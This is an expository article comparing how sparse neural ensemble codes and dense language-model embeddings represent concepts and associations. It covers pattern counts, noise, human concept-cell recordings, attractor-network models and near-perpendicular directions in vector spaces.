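# The capacity of sparse ensemble codes and dense embeddings for representing associations

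## What the two codes are and what capacity can mean

A sparse ensemble code represents each concept by activating a small set of units from a large pool. A dense embedding represents each concept as a list of numbers, most of them nonzero. Parts of the human brain appear to use something like a sparse ensemble code, with neurons as the units. Language models represent words and concepts as dense embeddings of a few thousand numbers. In both schemes, related concepts such as Paris and France can have similar patterns. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have used the word "capacity" for at least four different measures of how much such codes can hold, and a code that does well on one measure can do badly on another.

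### Neurons, vectors and embeddings

Neurons are brain cells that communicate mainly by firing short electrical impulses. A neuron's firing rate varies, but theorists often simplify it to two states, active (1) and inactive (0). The neurons that become active together for one concept are that concept's *ensemble*, also called an assembly or engram. According to the 2014 review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, a picture of a person, or the person's written name, activates only part of the ensemble, and that part then activates the rest. Neuroscientists call this pattern completion.

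In *Sparse coding in the primate cortex*, Földiák (2002) sorts codes by the fraction of neurons active at any one time. This fraction is the *sparsity*, γ, and a smaller γ means a sparser code. In a local code, each item has its own neuron, as each letter has its own key on a keyboard. In a dense code, about half the neurons are active for any item, as in ASCII, which represents each character on a computer as a string of ones and zeros. A sparse code lies between these extremes, with a small fraction of the neurons active for each item, though that can still be many neurons.

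An artificial neuron is simpler. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as one output of a step that multiplies the inputs by weights and adds a constant. The value of that output is the neuron's *activation*. The activations of *d* neurons, taken in order, form a *vector*, which one can picture as an arrow in *d*-dimensional space.

The *inner product* measures the similarity of two vectors in both kinds of code. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so for (1, 2) and (3, 1) it is 3 + 2 = 5, and for (1, 2) and (2, −1) it is 2 − 2 = 0. It is positive when the vectors point roughly the same way and zero when they are perpendicular. When all the entries are ones and zeros, it is the number of active units that two patterns share. Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and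 their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, use this number as an *overlap* score. In one of their examples, two 40-unit patterns have four active units each and share three of them, so the overlap is 3.

An *embedding* is the vector that a model assigns to a word, a concept or a text. Meaning usually corresponds to directions in the vector space rather than to single entries. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites the famous result for word embeddings that the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" is close to the one for "queen". A *feature* is a property that a network represents, and the paper treats each feature as a direction in the space of activations. An input with several features is represented by the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present.

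A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but a network can represent more than *d* features if it lets their directions overlap slightly, which is called *superposition*. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it by placing three colours at equal angles round a circle in two dimensions, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). Mixtures of at most two of these colours all land on different points. A mixture of all three can share a point with another colour: medium salmon lands on the same point as dark red, and white, the full sum of the three, lands on zero, as black does. The error that other active features cause in reading one feature is called *interference*, and superposition works only while few features are active together.

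### Thorpe's coloured shapes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe described several ways binary neurons could represent coloured shapes. Olah (2023) retells the example in *Distributed Representations*. Four colours and four shapes make 16 items.

The local code has 16 neurons, one for each combination, such as red triangle or red square. It is wasteful, and nothing learned about red triangles carries over to red squares. But it can represent any set of items at once, since each of the 2^16 = 65,536 possible sets has its own pattern. The *readout* is the operation by which a later stage recovers a concept from the code. The simplest kind is linear, in which one neuron adds up weighted inputs and fires if the sum exceeds a threshold. The local code is very easy to read because a linear readout can pick out any selection of items, for example black circles and white triangles but neither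 black triangles nor white circles.

The compositional code has eight neurons, four for colour and four for shape, and a red square activates the red neuron and the square neuron. Anything learned about red applies to every red thing, including shapes that have never appeared in red. However, the readout is weaker. No choice of weights lets a neuron fire only for black circles and white triangles. The sums black + circle and white + triangle would both have to exceed the threshold, while black + triangle and white + circle both fell short. This is impossible because the two pairs of sums contain the same four weights and so have the same total.

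Two objects at once cause a worse problem. A red square beside a blue circle activates red, blue, square and circle, and so does a blue square beside a red circle. Of the 120 possible pairs of different items, 72 differ in both colour and shape, and each of these shares its pattern with another pair. This ambiguity is the *binding problem*, and *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) calls it the "superposition catastrophe", using a red apple and a green pear as the example.

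Thorpe's dense code needs only four neurons, because four binary neurons have 2^4 = 16 patterns, one for each item. No neuron stands for red or for square any more, and a linear readout cannot pick out most colours or shapes. All 16 patterns are taken, so none is left for intermediate items such as Olah's purple square with rounded corners. The code also cannot represent two items at once. If 0011 stands for a red triangle and 0101 for a blue square, activating both gives 0111, which already stands for another item. No other assignment of patterns would solve this, because there are 120 pairs of items and only 16 patterns.

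The mixed code, which Thorpe called semi-distributed, keeps colours apart from shapes but represents each colour, and each shape, by a combination of neurons. For example, neurons A and B together represent green, and D and E together represent square. Four colours then need fewer than four neurons, and learning about green still carries over to all green things. However, using fewer neurons limits how well the code can represent several items at once. Two colours together activate all the neurons of both, which can include all the neurons of a third colour. This adds to the binding ambiguity that the compositional code already has. Olah is interested in how composition and superposition compete for the same representational space.

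A language model's embedding is dense in a different sense from Thorpe's four-neuron code, which gives each item its own arbitrary pattern. An embedding is dense only in that most of its entries are nonzero. It may still be compositional, as the sum with "king" and "queen" suggests. Elhage and colleagues point out that every neuron can help represent every input even when a network has no more features than dimensions, and so no superposition. Counting active units therefore does not reveal which of Thorpe's strategies a network follows.

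The binding problem affects both brains and models. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) reviews psychological findings that people who process a display in a hurry often combine the colour of one object with the shape of another, and that they avoid this error by attending to one object at a time. The team then showed single coloured shapes to Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, and compared the similarities among its internal vectors with those expected from two ideal codes. The correlation was 0.93 for a compositional code and 0.63 for a code that gives each combination its own representation. In a search task with many objects, the model's attention went mainly to wrong objects that shared a feature with the target.

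A limit on one vector does not necessarily limit the whole model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much information image models carry about which features belong to which object. The single vector that summarises an image carried less than half of this information, while the full set of vectors for the parts of the image carried nearly all of it. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that models that handle both images and text distinguish objects using a spatial index that does not depend on the objects' appearance, and traced binding errors to failures of that index.

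### Four quantities with one name

Much of the disagreement about capacity comes from mixing up these four:

1. The *pattern count* is the number of distinct patterns that a code allows.
2. The *simultaneous load* is the number of concepts that can be active at once while a readout still recovers each of them.
3. The *expressible associations* are the sets of links that similarity between codes can reproduce, with linked concepts similar and unlinked ones dissimilar.
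4. The *stored associations* are the links that the connections between units can hold, so that one pattern brings back another.

Földiák rates the three kinds of code on all of these except the expressible associations:

| Code | Pattern count | Simultaneous load | Stored associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | very low | unlimited | limited |
| Sparse | high | several | high |
| Dense | very high | one | low |

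The dense code has the highest pattern count, but by this rating it represents one item at a time and stores few associations. Saying that one code "holds more" is therefore meaningless without specifying the column.

### Why the pattern count settles little

Take 1,000 binary units. If exactly 20 are active at a time, the number of patterns is the number of ways to choose 20 units from 1,000:

1000! / (20! × 980!) ≈ 3.4 × 10^41.

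A sparse code with 20 of 1,000 units active has about 2^138 patterns, so a pattern carries at most 138 bits. A dense code, in which any number of units may be active, has 2^1000 patterns, about 10^301, and a pattern carries up to 1,000 bits. A local code on the same units has 1,000 patterns, or about 10 bits. The dense code therefore has by far the most patterns. The sparse code does better than the dense code if activity is the scarce resource, as it may be in a brain, where every impulse uses energy. It conveys about 7 bits for each active unit (138 divided by 20), while the dense code, with 500 units active on average, conveys 2.

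A brain would never reach either total. In *Sparse coding*, Földiák and Endres (2008) estimate that giving every moment of a lifetime its own pattern takes only about 40 extra neurons. That is enough because 2^40 is about 1.1 trillion, or more than 400 patterns for each second of an 80-year life. Földiák had already called the number of patterns a dense code can represent "largely superfluous" for this reason.

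Noise matters more than the total. Neurons misfire, so a later stage has to recognise a pattern from a damaged copy. If a code uses all 2^1000 patterns, one wrong unit turns a valid pattern into another valid pattern and nothing reveals the error. Ahmad and Hawkins work out how a sparse code fares. Suppose there are 1,024 units with 20 active in each pattern, and the readout accepts a match when at least 10 active units coincide, so that half of them may be wrong. The patterns that share exactly *b* active units with a given one number

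C(20, *b*) × C(1004, 20 − *b*),

where C(*n*, *w*) is the number of ways to choose *w* things from *n*: the *b* shared units come from the pattern's own 20 and the rest from the other 1,004. Adding this up from *b* = 10 to *b* = 20 and dividing by the total C(1024, 20) gives the chance that a random pattern matches by accident. It is less than 1 in 10^13. With only four active units and a threshold of two, the chance is 1 in 14,587, so very small ensembles are risky even in a large pool.

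Dense codes can also resist noise if they leave most of their possible patterns unused. Földiák rates their fault tolerance "very high", whereas *Sparse Distributed Representations (SDRs)*, a page on the forum of Numenta, the company where Ahmad and Hawkins worked, describes them as having none. They are describing different codes. The forum page is referring to ASCII, which gives a meaning to most of its patterns. Földiák is referring to a dense code that uses a tiny fraction of its 2^*N* patterns and can therefore keep them far apart. Two random patterns over 1,000 units, for example, differ in about 500 places.

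Capacity also depends on the readout, so a capacity figure is incomplete unless it states which readout it assumes. Foldiak and Endres argue that a single neuron cannot decode a dense pattern over more than a few thousand neurons, and that doing so may require a network of several layers. For language models, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives a gap between what linear and nonlinear readouts can recover, but finds that even with a linear readout, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

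Simultaneous load shows the advantage of sparseness most clearly. Ahmad and Hawkins superimpose *M* patterns by switching on every unit that any of them uses, and then compute how often a random pattern outside the set would appear to be in it. With *n* units and *w* active in each pattern, the chance is

(1 − (1 − *w*/*n*)^*M*)^*w*.

The inner power is the chance that a given unit stays off in all *M* patterns, so the outer bracket is the chance that it is on in at least one. A false match requires all *w* of the outsider's units to be on. With 1,024 units, 20 of them active per pattern, and 20 patterns superimposed, the chance of a false match is about 1 in 5.5 billion. At 40 patterns it is still below 1 in 100,000. With dense patterns of 512 active units, superimposing ten makes a random outsider look present about 60 per cent of the time, but superimposing five does so only about once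 in 10 million tries. Földiák's figure of one therefore fits codes that use most of their possible patterns, but is too strict for codes that use few of them.

A code can have plenty of patterns for concepts and still be unable to represent some combinations of associations. Suppose each concept has two neurons, and two concepts are associated if they share one. Paris can share one neuron with the Seine and the other with fashion, which leaves the Seine and fashion unassociated with each other. A third associate of Paris, such as the Louvre, must then share a neuron that the Seine or fashion already uses, so it becomes associated with one of them whether or not it should. Larger ensembles would help, but a larger pool of neurons would not, because Paris would still have only two to share.

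Stored associations depend on the strengths of connections as well as on the patterns. According to Földiák, a memory can store more patterns when they are sparse because each one contains less information. Rolls and Treves (1990), in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, accept that sparse coding can raise the storage capacity of some associative networks and examine how generally this holds. Their claim is more cautious than the one Földiák's table suggests.

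### Two ways to hold an association

An association is a link by which one concept makes another easier to retrieve. It can lie in the codes themselves. If two ensembles share neurons, or two vectors have a large inner product, activating one concept partly activates the other. *When shared concept cells support associations* (Gastaldi, Schwalger and colleagues, 2021) models this arrangement for ensembles. An association can also lie in the connections between ensembles that share no neurons. *Memory replay in balanced recurrent networks* (Chenkov, Sprekeler and Kempter, 2017) simulates a chain of ensembles in which activity in one sets off the next. Connections within each ensemble amplify the signal, so the chain needs fewer connections between ensembles.

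The two arrangements use different resources. Association by overlap uses neurons that could otherwise distinguish the two ensembles, so the more neurons they share, the harder they are to tell apart. Association by connection does not change the codes, but it uses synapses or, in an artificial network, weights.

Overlap alone also gives only an *untyped* link, which shows that Paris is associated with France but not how. The inner product of two vectors is the same in either order, whereas "capital of" is a *typed* relation that runs from Paris to France but not the reverse. Földiák makes a related distinction between the degree of similarity and its kind. If each concept has a random ensemble, a readout can detect whether the concept is present and little else, but if the units stand for meaningful properties, the particular units two ensembles share indicate how the concepts are alike.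 In embeddings, the kind of relation can lie in the difference between two vectors; Olah cites the directions for "gender" and "plural" in word embeddings. In both codes, a readout needs more than a single similarity score to identify the kind of relation, and a code that can store a great many untyped links may store far fewer typed ones.

### Three positions

One view is that sparse ensembles hold more, because neurons that belong to many ensembles let a brain store more concepts and associations. Another is that dense embeddings hold more, because a vector of real numbers can take far more distinguishable states than the same number of mostly silent units. A third is that the two are equivalent, because a dense embedding is a sparse list of active features in different coordinates.

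Each view has some published support. *Formation and retrieval of cell assemblies*, a 2024 simulation of part of the mouse hippocampus, argues that sharing neurons can increase the number of experiences a network encodes. The exponential result in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* favours dense embeddings. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) expresses equivalence most neatly. It models a language model's vector for an input *x* as *f*(*x*) = *A z*(*x*), where *z*(*x*) is a long list of feature strengths with at most *K* nonzero entries and the matrix *A* turns that list into a dense vector. Few authors directly compare the capacity of brains and language models, so the case for each view has to combine results on biological memory and artificial networks that researchers obtained for other purposes.

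## The case that shared neurons give brains more room for associations

Gastaldi and colleagues use a sparsity of 0.23 per cent for the human medial temporal lobe, the region around the hippocampus on which memory for facts and events depends. At that sparsity, the region could represent only 434 concepts if no neuron belonged to more than one ensemble. A larger region could represent no more, since its ensembles would be larger too. The sparsity is an indirect estimate, based on how often an electrode finds a neuron that responds to a given picture. People know thousands of concepts, so if the estimate is roughly right, the average neuron in the region must belong to several ensembles.

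On the view examined here, shared neurons also encode associations between concepts. To link Paris with the Louvre, some neurons in one concept's ensemble only have to join the other's. The remaining neurons still distinguish the two, and the ensembles for other concepts don't change. A single experience can be enough to form the link, even if the concepts had nothing in common before. In *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, a recent statement of this view, Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026) treat such arbitrary links as the basis of memory for events. One of their examples is a neuron that fired to pictures of Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not to other cast members.

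The capacity in question is the expressible associations, and the comparison is with ensembles that share nothing.

### Neurons that take on a second concept

The most direct evidence comes from patients with severe epilepsy whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015), in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, recorded from 14 such patients in 25 sessions of about half an hour each. They showed each patient about 105 pictures of people, animals and places and noted which ones the neurons responded to. They then chose three to eight pairs, each combining a person or animal with a landmark, in which at least one neuron fired to one picture but not the other. For each pair, they made a composite picture with the person or animal in front of the landmark. The patients saw these composites,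 saw the single pictures again, and had to pick the landmark that went with each person or animal.

One neuron in a patient's hippocampus fired 13.1 times a second in response to a picture of the patient's relative and 3.6 times a second in response to the Eiffel Tower, no more than its background rate. After the patient had seen the relative in front of the tower once, the neuron's rate for the tower alone rose to 7.6. Its average rate for the other landmarks fell from 5.3 to 3.8.

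The team recorded 613 units, each either a single neuron or a few that the electrode could not separate. Before learning, 51 of them responded to at least one picture. Of these, 21 (41 per cent) began to respond selectively to the partner picture, compared with the two or three expected by chance. Fourteen of the 21 had first responded to a person and began responding to a landmark, and seven did the reverse. Patients needed a median of two trials to learn a pair, and the units' firing rose at about the moment of learning. Learning rarely recruited new neurons. Of the 562 units that had responded to no picture beforehand, only three changed their response to a pair more than to the other pictures.

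Responses to unpaired pictures did not change significantly, which fits the claim that a new link leaves everything else unchanged. But the link made the two pictures of a pair harder to tell apart. A simple classifier using the 21 units that had begun responding to a picture's partner distinguished the two 72 per cent of the time before learning and 56 per cent afterwards, when guessing would give 50.

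Half an hour of learning gives little evidence about whether such links last. *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* (De Falco, Ison and colleagues, 2016) examined associations that people already had. In 99 sessions, 49 patients saw about 100 pictures of people and places they knew, six times each, with nothing to learn. Twelve of the patients rated how strongly they associated some of the pictures with each other. For the full set, the team estimated associations by comparing the number of web pages that mention two names together with the number that mention each name separately.

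In total, 261 units responded to more than one picture, and pictures that shared a unit were more strongly associated than other pairs. For single neurons, this held both within a category, such as two actors, and across categories, such as an actor and a place. The fame of the people and places did not explain the result. Neighbouring neurons did not tend to respond to related concepts, so neurons in the region do not seem to be grouped by topic. This lack of grouping would suit a system that has to link any concept with any other.

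De Falco and colleagues estimated how much associated ensembles overlap by comparing, across all 550 units with at least one response, how often a unit responded to both pictures of a pair with how often it responded to only one. The estimated overlap rose with the strength of the association and levelled off at about 4 per cent, compared with 1 per cent or less for unrelated pictures. Gastaldi and colleagues quote the same results as 4–5 per cent and under 1 per cent. These figures are averages over a few hundred units from many brains, because nobody can yet identify every member of two ensembles and count the neurons they share.

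The large drop from 41 per cent just after learning to 4 per cent for old associations led De Falco and colleagues to infer that only a small fraction of the neurons that take on a new link keep it. They may be right, but they did not follow the same neurons over time, and the two studies counted responses differently. Ison and colleagues accepted any statistically significant rise in firing, whereas De Falco and colleagues counted only responses at least five standard deviations above the neuron's baseline. Fewer shared neurons meet the stricter criterion, so part of the drop may come from the difference in counting.

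The shared responses might also reflect appearance rather than meaning, since two actors may look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga discuss a study that reported neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala tuned to visual features of faces. They object that the study showed each picture only once and used a lenient criterion for what counted as a response. They add that the neurons responded after about 438 milliseconds, which is late for visual perception. In the recordings of De Falco and colleagues, three measures of visual similarity explained the shared responses less well than the association scores did.

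### How much two ensembles can share

If Paris and the Louvre share too few neurons, thinking of one will not help recall the other, but if they share too many, a person cannot think of one alone. Gastaldi and colleagues calculated both limits in an *attractor network*, a network whose activity settles into one of several stored patterns.

Each model neuron *i* has a firing rate *r_i* that moves towards a value set by its total input *h_i*:

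τ d*r_i*/d*t* = −*r_i* + φ(*h_i*)

The constant τ sets how quickly the rates change. The function φ is an S-shaped curve that stays near zero while the input is below a threshold and climbs to a maximum above it. The input is the sum of the other neurons' rates, each multiplied by the strength of its connection. Neurons in the same ensemble excite each other, while members and non-members weakly inhibit each other. The result is pattern completion, in which part of an ensemble activates the rest.

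Following thousands of separate rates is unwieldy, so the team uses one number per concept, the similarity *m*. It is close to 1 when the concept's ensemble is firing and close to 0 when the network is at rest. For two concepts in a very large network, the equations reduce to

τ d*m*₁/d*t* = −*m*₁ + *F*₁(*m*₁, *m*₂)

τ d*m*₂/d*t* = −*m*₂ + *F*₂(*m*₁, *m*₂)

where *F*₁ and *F*₂ depend on *c*, the fraction of each ensemble that the two concepts share. The network stops changing where both right-hand sides are zero. Such a state is a *fixed point*, and it is stable if the network returns to it after a small disturbance. When the two ensembles share neurons only by chance, there are four stable fixed points: rest (0, 0), the first concept alone (1, 0), the second alone (0, 1), and both together.

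The upper limit on overlap depends on how much input the shared neurons provide. Inputs are scaled so that a fully active ensemble gives each of its members an input of 1. When only Paris is active, the neurons it shares with the Louvre fire. These make up a fraction *c* of the Louvre's ensemble, so each remaining Louvre neuron receives an input of about *c*. If *c* exceeds the threshold, those neurons fire too, and the two concepts merge because Paris can no longer be active alone. The threshold is 0.25 in the basic setting, so the limit is about 25 per cent. A more gradual response curve lowers it to 22 per cent, while response curves taken from a visual area of the macaque brain give a limit of 34 per cent.

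The basic setting has no lower limit on overlap beyond chance, because even two unrelated concepts can be active together. The team suspected that this was an artefact and added inhibition in proportion to the network's total activity, with a strength of 0.5 and a threshold of zero. One active ensemble produces an inhibition of 0.5, so the Louvre neurons become active only if *c* is greater than 0.5, and the upper limit becomes 50 per cent. Two active ensembles that share no neurons produce an inhibition of 1, which cancels the input of 1 that each neuron gets from its own ensemble, so joint recall fails. Sharing helps because overlapping ensembles contain fewer neurons in total and so cause less inhibition. Gastaldi and colleagues found that joint recall became possible above 5 per cent overlap. The threshold and the steepness of the curve also differ between the two settings, so inhibition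 alone does not account for the rise in the upper limit from 22 to 50 per cent.

The 4–5 per cent from the human recordings is far below all of these upper limits but at the lower one. With weaker inhibition, the lower limit falls to chance and the human figure is well above it. Nobody has measured the relevant properties of neurons in the human hippocampus, so it is unknown which case applies. The 41 per cent that Ison and colleagues found just after learning is harder to explain. If it were a true overlap, it would merge the two concepts in both the basic setting and the macaque one, yet the patients still distinguished the person from the landmark. Perhaps a neuron that fires somewhat more to a new partner is not yet a full member of the partner's ensemble. If it is, inhibition has to be strong.

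Overlap can also carry activity from one concept to the next, as when one memory leads to another. To model this, Gastaldi and colleagues made inhibition rise and fall, imitating hippocampal rhythms, and made neurons less excitable after firing. When inhibition peaks, the old concept and a candidate successor are both weakly active. When it drops, the new concept replaces the old one, whose neurons are now less excitable. With 20 per cent sharing, the network activated every concept in groups of two or four, but in a group of 16 it fell into a loop before reaching them all. With sharing at chance level, the chains of activation failed. Chance overlaps were enough in earlier models because each memory occupied 10 per cent of the neurons. When each memory occupies only 0.2 per cent, chance overlaps are too small to cause unwanted transitions, but the intended transitions need extra shared neurons.

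When a concept has several partners, context can determine which one it activates. In another simulation, a person's ensemble overlapped with those of two companions, one connected with Barcelona and the other with Pisa. Activating the person alone favoured neither companion, but adding one of the cities activated the companion connected with it. The overlaps determined which companion became active, but both companions also needed a weak outside input throughout.

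### How many partners one concept can have

In a region of 10 million neurons (*N*) with a sparsity (γ) of 0.23 per cent, each ensemble has 23,000 neurons. Two unrelated ensembles share about 53 neurons by chance (γ²*N*), while two associated ensembles with a 4.5 per cent overlap share 1,035. The contrast remains in a much smaller region. Gastaldi and Gerstner (2024), in *A computational framework for memory engrams*, assume 200,000 neurons, which gives ensembles of 460 neurons, with one or two shared by chance.

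If each partner of Paris uses its own separate block of 1,035 Paris neurons, 22 partners use 22,770 of the 23,000 neurons, and the remaining 230 are too few for another. Anyone who knows Paris well has more than 22 associations with it.

Letting the blocks overlap solves this problem. If each partner takes its 1,035 Paris neurons at random, any two partners share about 47 of them (4.5 per cent of 1,035) and about 48 more by chance elsewhere. The total of 95 neurons is 0.4 per cent of an ensemble, which is still within the range De Falco and colleagues found for unrelated concepts. The Louvre and the Seine can therefore both be partners of Paris without becoming partners of each other. With 100 partners, the average Paris neuron also belongs to four or five of their ensembles, so giving a concept many partners depends on neurons that each represent a group of concepts.

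However, reusing neurons also creates overlap between concepts that aren't directly associated. Each partner that two such concepts have in common adds about 0.2 per cent to their overlap, so with about 20 common partners they would overlap as much as directly associated concepts do. This would often be useful, since concepts with that many common partners are usually related. But the brain could prevent this overlap only by choosing the shared neurons less randomly.

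Anari, Daskalakis and colleagues (2018), in *Smoothed Analysis of Discrete Tensor Decomposition and Assemblies of Neurons*, give guarantees of this kind. They treat concepts as points and associations as lines between them, and ask when ensembles of *K* neurons can represent the resulting graph. Associated ensembles must share at least *a* neurons, and unassociated ones may share at most a smaller number *b*. They set *a* at about 8 per cent of *K* and *b* at about 4 per cent, both higher than the figures of De Falco and colleagues. If each association used a separate block of neurons, a concept could then have at most 12 partners. They prove that ensembles can represent every graph in which no concept has more than 2*K*/*a* partners, which is 25. If the graph is a tree, meaning it has no closed loops, the limit rises to 2*K*²/*a*², or about 312.

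Those constructions place each neuron precisely, and Anari and colleagues doubt that a brain could carry them out. They therefore consider a looser method that builds new ensembles only by combining old ones and sampling from them at random. This method guarantees only *K*/(*e* × *a*) partners, where *e* is about 2.718, which gives four partners at their 8 per cent and eight at 4.5 per cent. These guarantees cover even the most awkward possible drawing, and other drawings can allow more partners. For example, a hundred concepts that are all associated with one another are easy to represent, since they can all share the same block.

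Gastaldi and colleagues built groups of this kind in a network of 100,000 neurons, making 16 ensembles of 200 neurons each, with every pair sharing 8. Without sharing, the ensembles would have used 3,200 neurons, but they used about 2,400. If each shared neuron had belonged to exactly two ensembles, the total would have been 2,240 (3,200 minus 8 for each of the 120 pairs), so some must have belonged to three or more.

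The number of concepts a neuron helps represent depends on the method used to build the group of ensembles, even when every pair of ensembles shares the same number of neurons. The team tried three methods. The first draws all the ensembles from a common pool. The second starts from a small core of neurons that belong to nearly every ensemble. The third adds ensembles one at a time, taking just enough neurons from each earlier one to reach the required overlap. They compared the results with recordings of 4,066 human neurons. A sizeable fraction of these responded to five or six concepts, and a few responded to ten or more. Only the third method reproduced these proportions. Real neurons probably respond to more concepts than the recordings show, since each patient saw only about 100 pictures. But the experimenters had chosen some of the pictures to suit the patient's interests, which made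 responses more likely.

Pairwise overlaps don't settle this matter, because if each pair among three ensembles shares ten neurons, it may be the same ten every time or three different tens. Anari and colleagues show that the sizes of overlaps among three, four or some other small number of ensembles are enough to settle it, on two conditions. The number of measured overlaps must be sufficiently larger than the number of different kinds of neuron, where neurons of one kind belong to exactly the same ensembles. The memberships must also contain a little randomness, which rules out specially contrived cases. Their algorithm arranges the overlaps in a many-dimensional table, or tensor. This table is a sum of simple terms, one for each kind of neuron, and the algorithm separates them. Overlaps within small groups can therefore determine a whole web of associations. However, the theorem applies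 to an observer who has the full table, and does not show that a later stage of the brain could recover the associations in this way.

### Association as an operation

*Brain computation by assemblies of neurons* (Papadimitriou, Vempala and colleagues, 2020) shows how the shared neurons, which we have so far taken as given, could arise. Its Assembly Calculus is a set of operations on ensembles, or assemblies, in a simplified brain. An area has *n* neurons with random connections. At each step, only the *k* neurons with the strongest input fire. A connection from one neuron to another grows stronger whenever the first fires and the second fires at the next step. In a typical simulation, *n* is 10 million, *k* is 10,000, and any two neurons have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being connected.

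An assembly forms when a parent assembly in another area fires repeatedly. The *k* winners change at first, then settle into a fixed set that will fire whenever the parent does. Two assemblies become associated when their parents fire at the same time, because some neurons in each assembly then receive enough input to join the other. Two assemblies would share about 10 neurons (*k*²/*n*) by chance. Papadimitriou and colleagues expect them to share 8 to 10 per cent of their neurons, or 800 to 1,000, after association. They take that range from the recordings of Ison and colleagues, and it is about twice the long-term figure of De Falco and colleagues.

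The result strengthens the case for shared neurons because the overlap comes from random wiring, competition and a simple learning rule, with no circuit designed to produce it. It also qualifies the idea that a concept keeps its ensemble. An assembly always has *k* neurons, so each neuron that joins displaces an existing one. A concept that kept forming new associations would keep losing neurons, along with any links those neurons carried.

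### Whether the shared neurons carry the link

A neuron may respond to both Paris and the Louvre even if the two ensembles share no neurons. If strong connections run from the Louvre ensemble to the Paris ensemble, seeing the Louvre reminds the patient of Paris, and the Paris neurons fire. An electrode next to one of them then records a response to both pictures. The overlap in responses would result from an association stored in the connections. The Assembly Calculus has a similar operation, called merge, which links two assemblies in different areas through a third that has strong connections to and from both.

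Timing offers some evidence, because a response that depends on being reminded should come later than a direct one. Of the 21 units that began responding to an associated picture in the experiment by Ison and colleagues, 13 responded to both pictures with no significant difference in delay, and 8 responded later to the new one. For older associations, De Falco and colleagues measured an average delay of 253 milliseconds, compared with 409 in an earlier study in which patients recalled a picture from a cue. They add that patients who see about 100 pictures with no learning task are unlikely to recall the same related item each time.

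This makes slow, deliberate recall an unlikely explanation for most of the shared responses, but it does not rule out a fast signal from one ensemble to another. A signal takes only a few milliseconds to cross a synapse, and the delays that De Falco and colleagues measured had a standard deviation of 129 milliseconds, so the extra delay could easily go unnoticed. There is also some support for links between separate groups of neurons. Mackay, Reber and colleagues (2024), in *Concept and location neurons in the human brain*, recorded neurons while patients learned where items belonged. When learning succeeded, concept cells in the hippocampus and nearby areas fired more strongly, and so did location-selective neurons in the parahippocampal cortex. This is what one would expect if connections linked the two groups, though it does not rule out shared neurons as well.

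In the model of Gastaldi and colleagues, the link between two concepts depends on both shared neurons and connections within ensembles. The shared neurons can activate the second concept only because connections within its ensemble spread their activity to its other neurons. Under strong inhibition, joint recall fails without the shared neurons, even when those connections are intact. The brain may not work this way. Gastaldi and Gerstner describe strong connections among the concept cells of one ensemble as a hypothesis and say they cannot exclude other explanations. Researchers also dispute whether the human hippocampus stores episodes in a sparse code, as *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* argues it does.

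A decisive test would silence only the shared neurons. If the patient could still recall Paris and the Louvre separately but no longer thought of one on seeing the other, the shared neurons would be carrying the link. Recording electrodes cannot silence neurons because they only pick up activity. The answer determines what limits capacity. If overlap carries the links, the size of an ensemble and the reuse of its neurons limit how many partners a concept can have. If overlap is only a trace, those limits do not apply, and capacity depends on how many links the connections can store.

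## The case that dense embeddings can represent more

An ensemble has a fixed number of neurons to share with its partners, a limit that doesn't apply to directions in a vector space. Although only *d* directions in a space of *d* dimensions can be exactly perpendicular, exponentially many can be nearly so. On this view, vectors of a few thousand numbers can represent a vast number of concepts, and the angle between two directions can show how closely the concepts are related.

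Capacity here means a strict pattern count, which includes only the patterns that a readout can distinguish from the others.

### Counting nearly perpendicular directions

The *cosine* of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 1 for vectors that point the same way to −1 for opposite ones. Suppose each concept has a direction of length 1, and a readout measures the concept by taking the inner product with that direction. The interference between two concepts is then the cosine between their directions. If the cosine between Paris and Belgium is 0.1, activating Paris adds 0.1 to the readout for Belgium, a tenth of what activating Belgium would add. Let ε be the largest absolute cosine at which the readout still works.

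Choosing directions at random already gives a large number. Let each vector have *d* entries of +1/√*d* or −1/√*d*, with a coin toss for each sign. Every entry is nonzero, so the code is fully dense. The cosine of two such vectors is a sum of *d* terms, each +1/*d* or −1/*d*, which mostly cancel. Its typical size is 1/√*d*, or 1/64 when *d* is 4,096. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, the chance that it reaches ε in either direction is at most

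2 exp(−*d*ε²/2).

Any *N* vectors form fewer than *N*²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that reach ε is less than

*N*² exp(−*d*ε²/2).

This expression equals 1 when *N* = exp(*d*ε²/4). If the expected number of bad pairs is below one, some choice of vectors must have none. A set of about exp(*d*ε²/4) directions can therefore have every pairwise cosine below ε.

| Dimensions | Largest cosine allowed | Directions that random choice guarantees |
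|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.05 | about 13 |
| 4,096 | 0.1 | about 28,000 |
| 4,096 | 0.2 | about 6 × 10^17 |
| 8,192 | 0.1 | about 780 million |
| 16,384 | 0.1 | about 6 × 10^17 |

The number of directions depends more on how much interference is tolerated (ε) than on dimension alone. Because the formula squares ε, doubling it has the same effect as quadrupling *d*. The formula gives only a lower bound. The first row is below the 4,096 perpendicular directions that exist, and careful placement can beat random choice. Still, 28,000 is only about seven directions per dimension, so "exponentially many" means little until we know how much interference the readout can tolerate.

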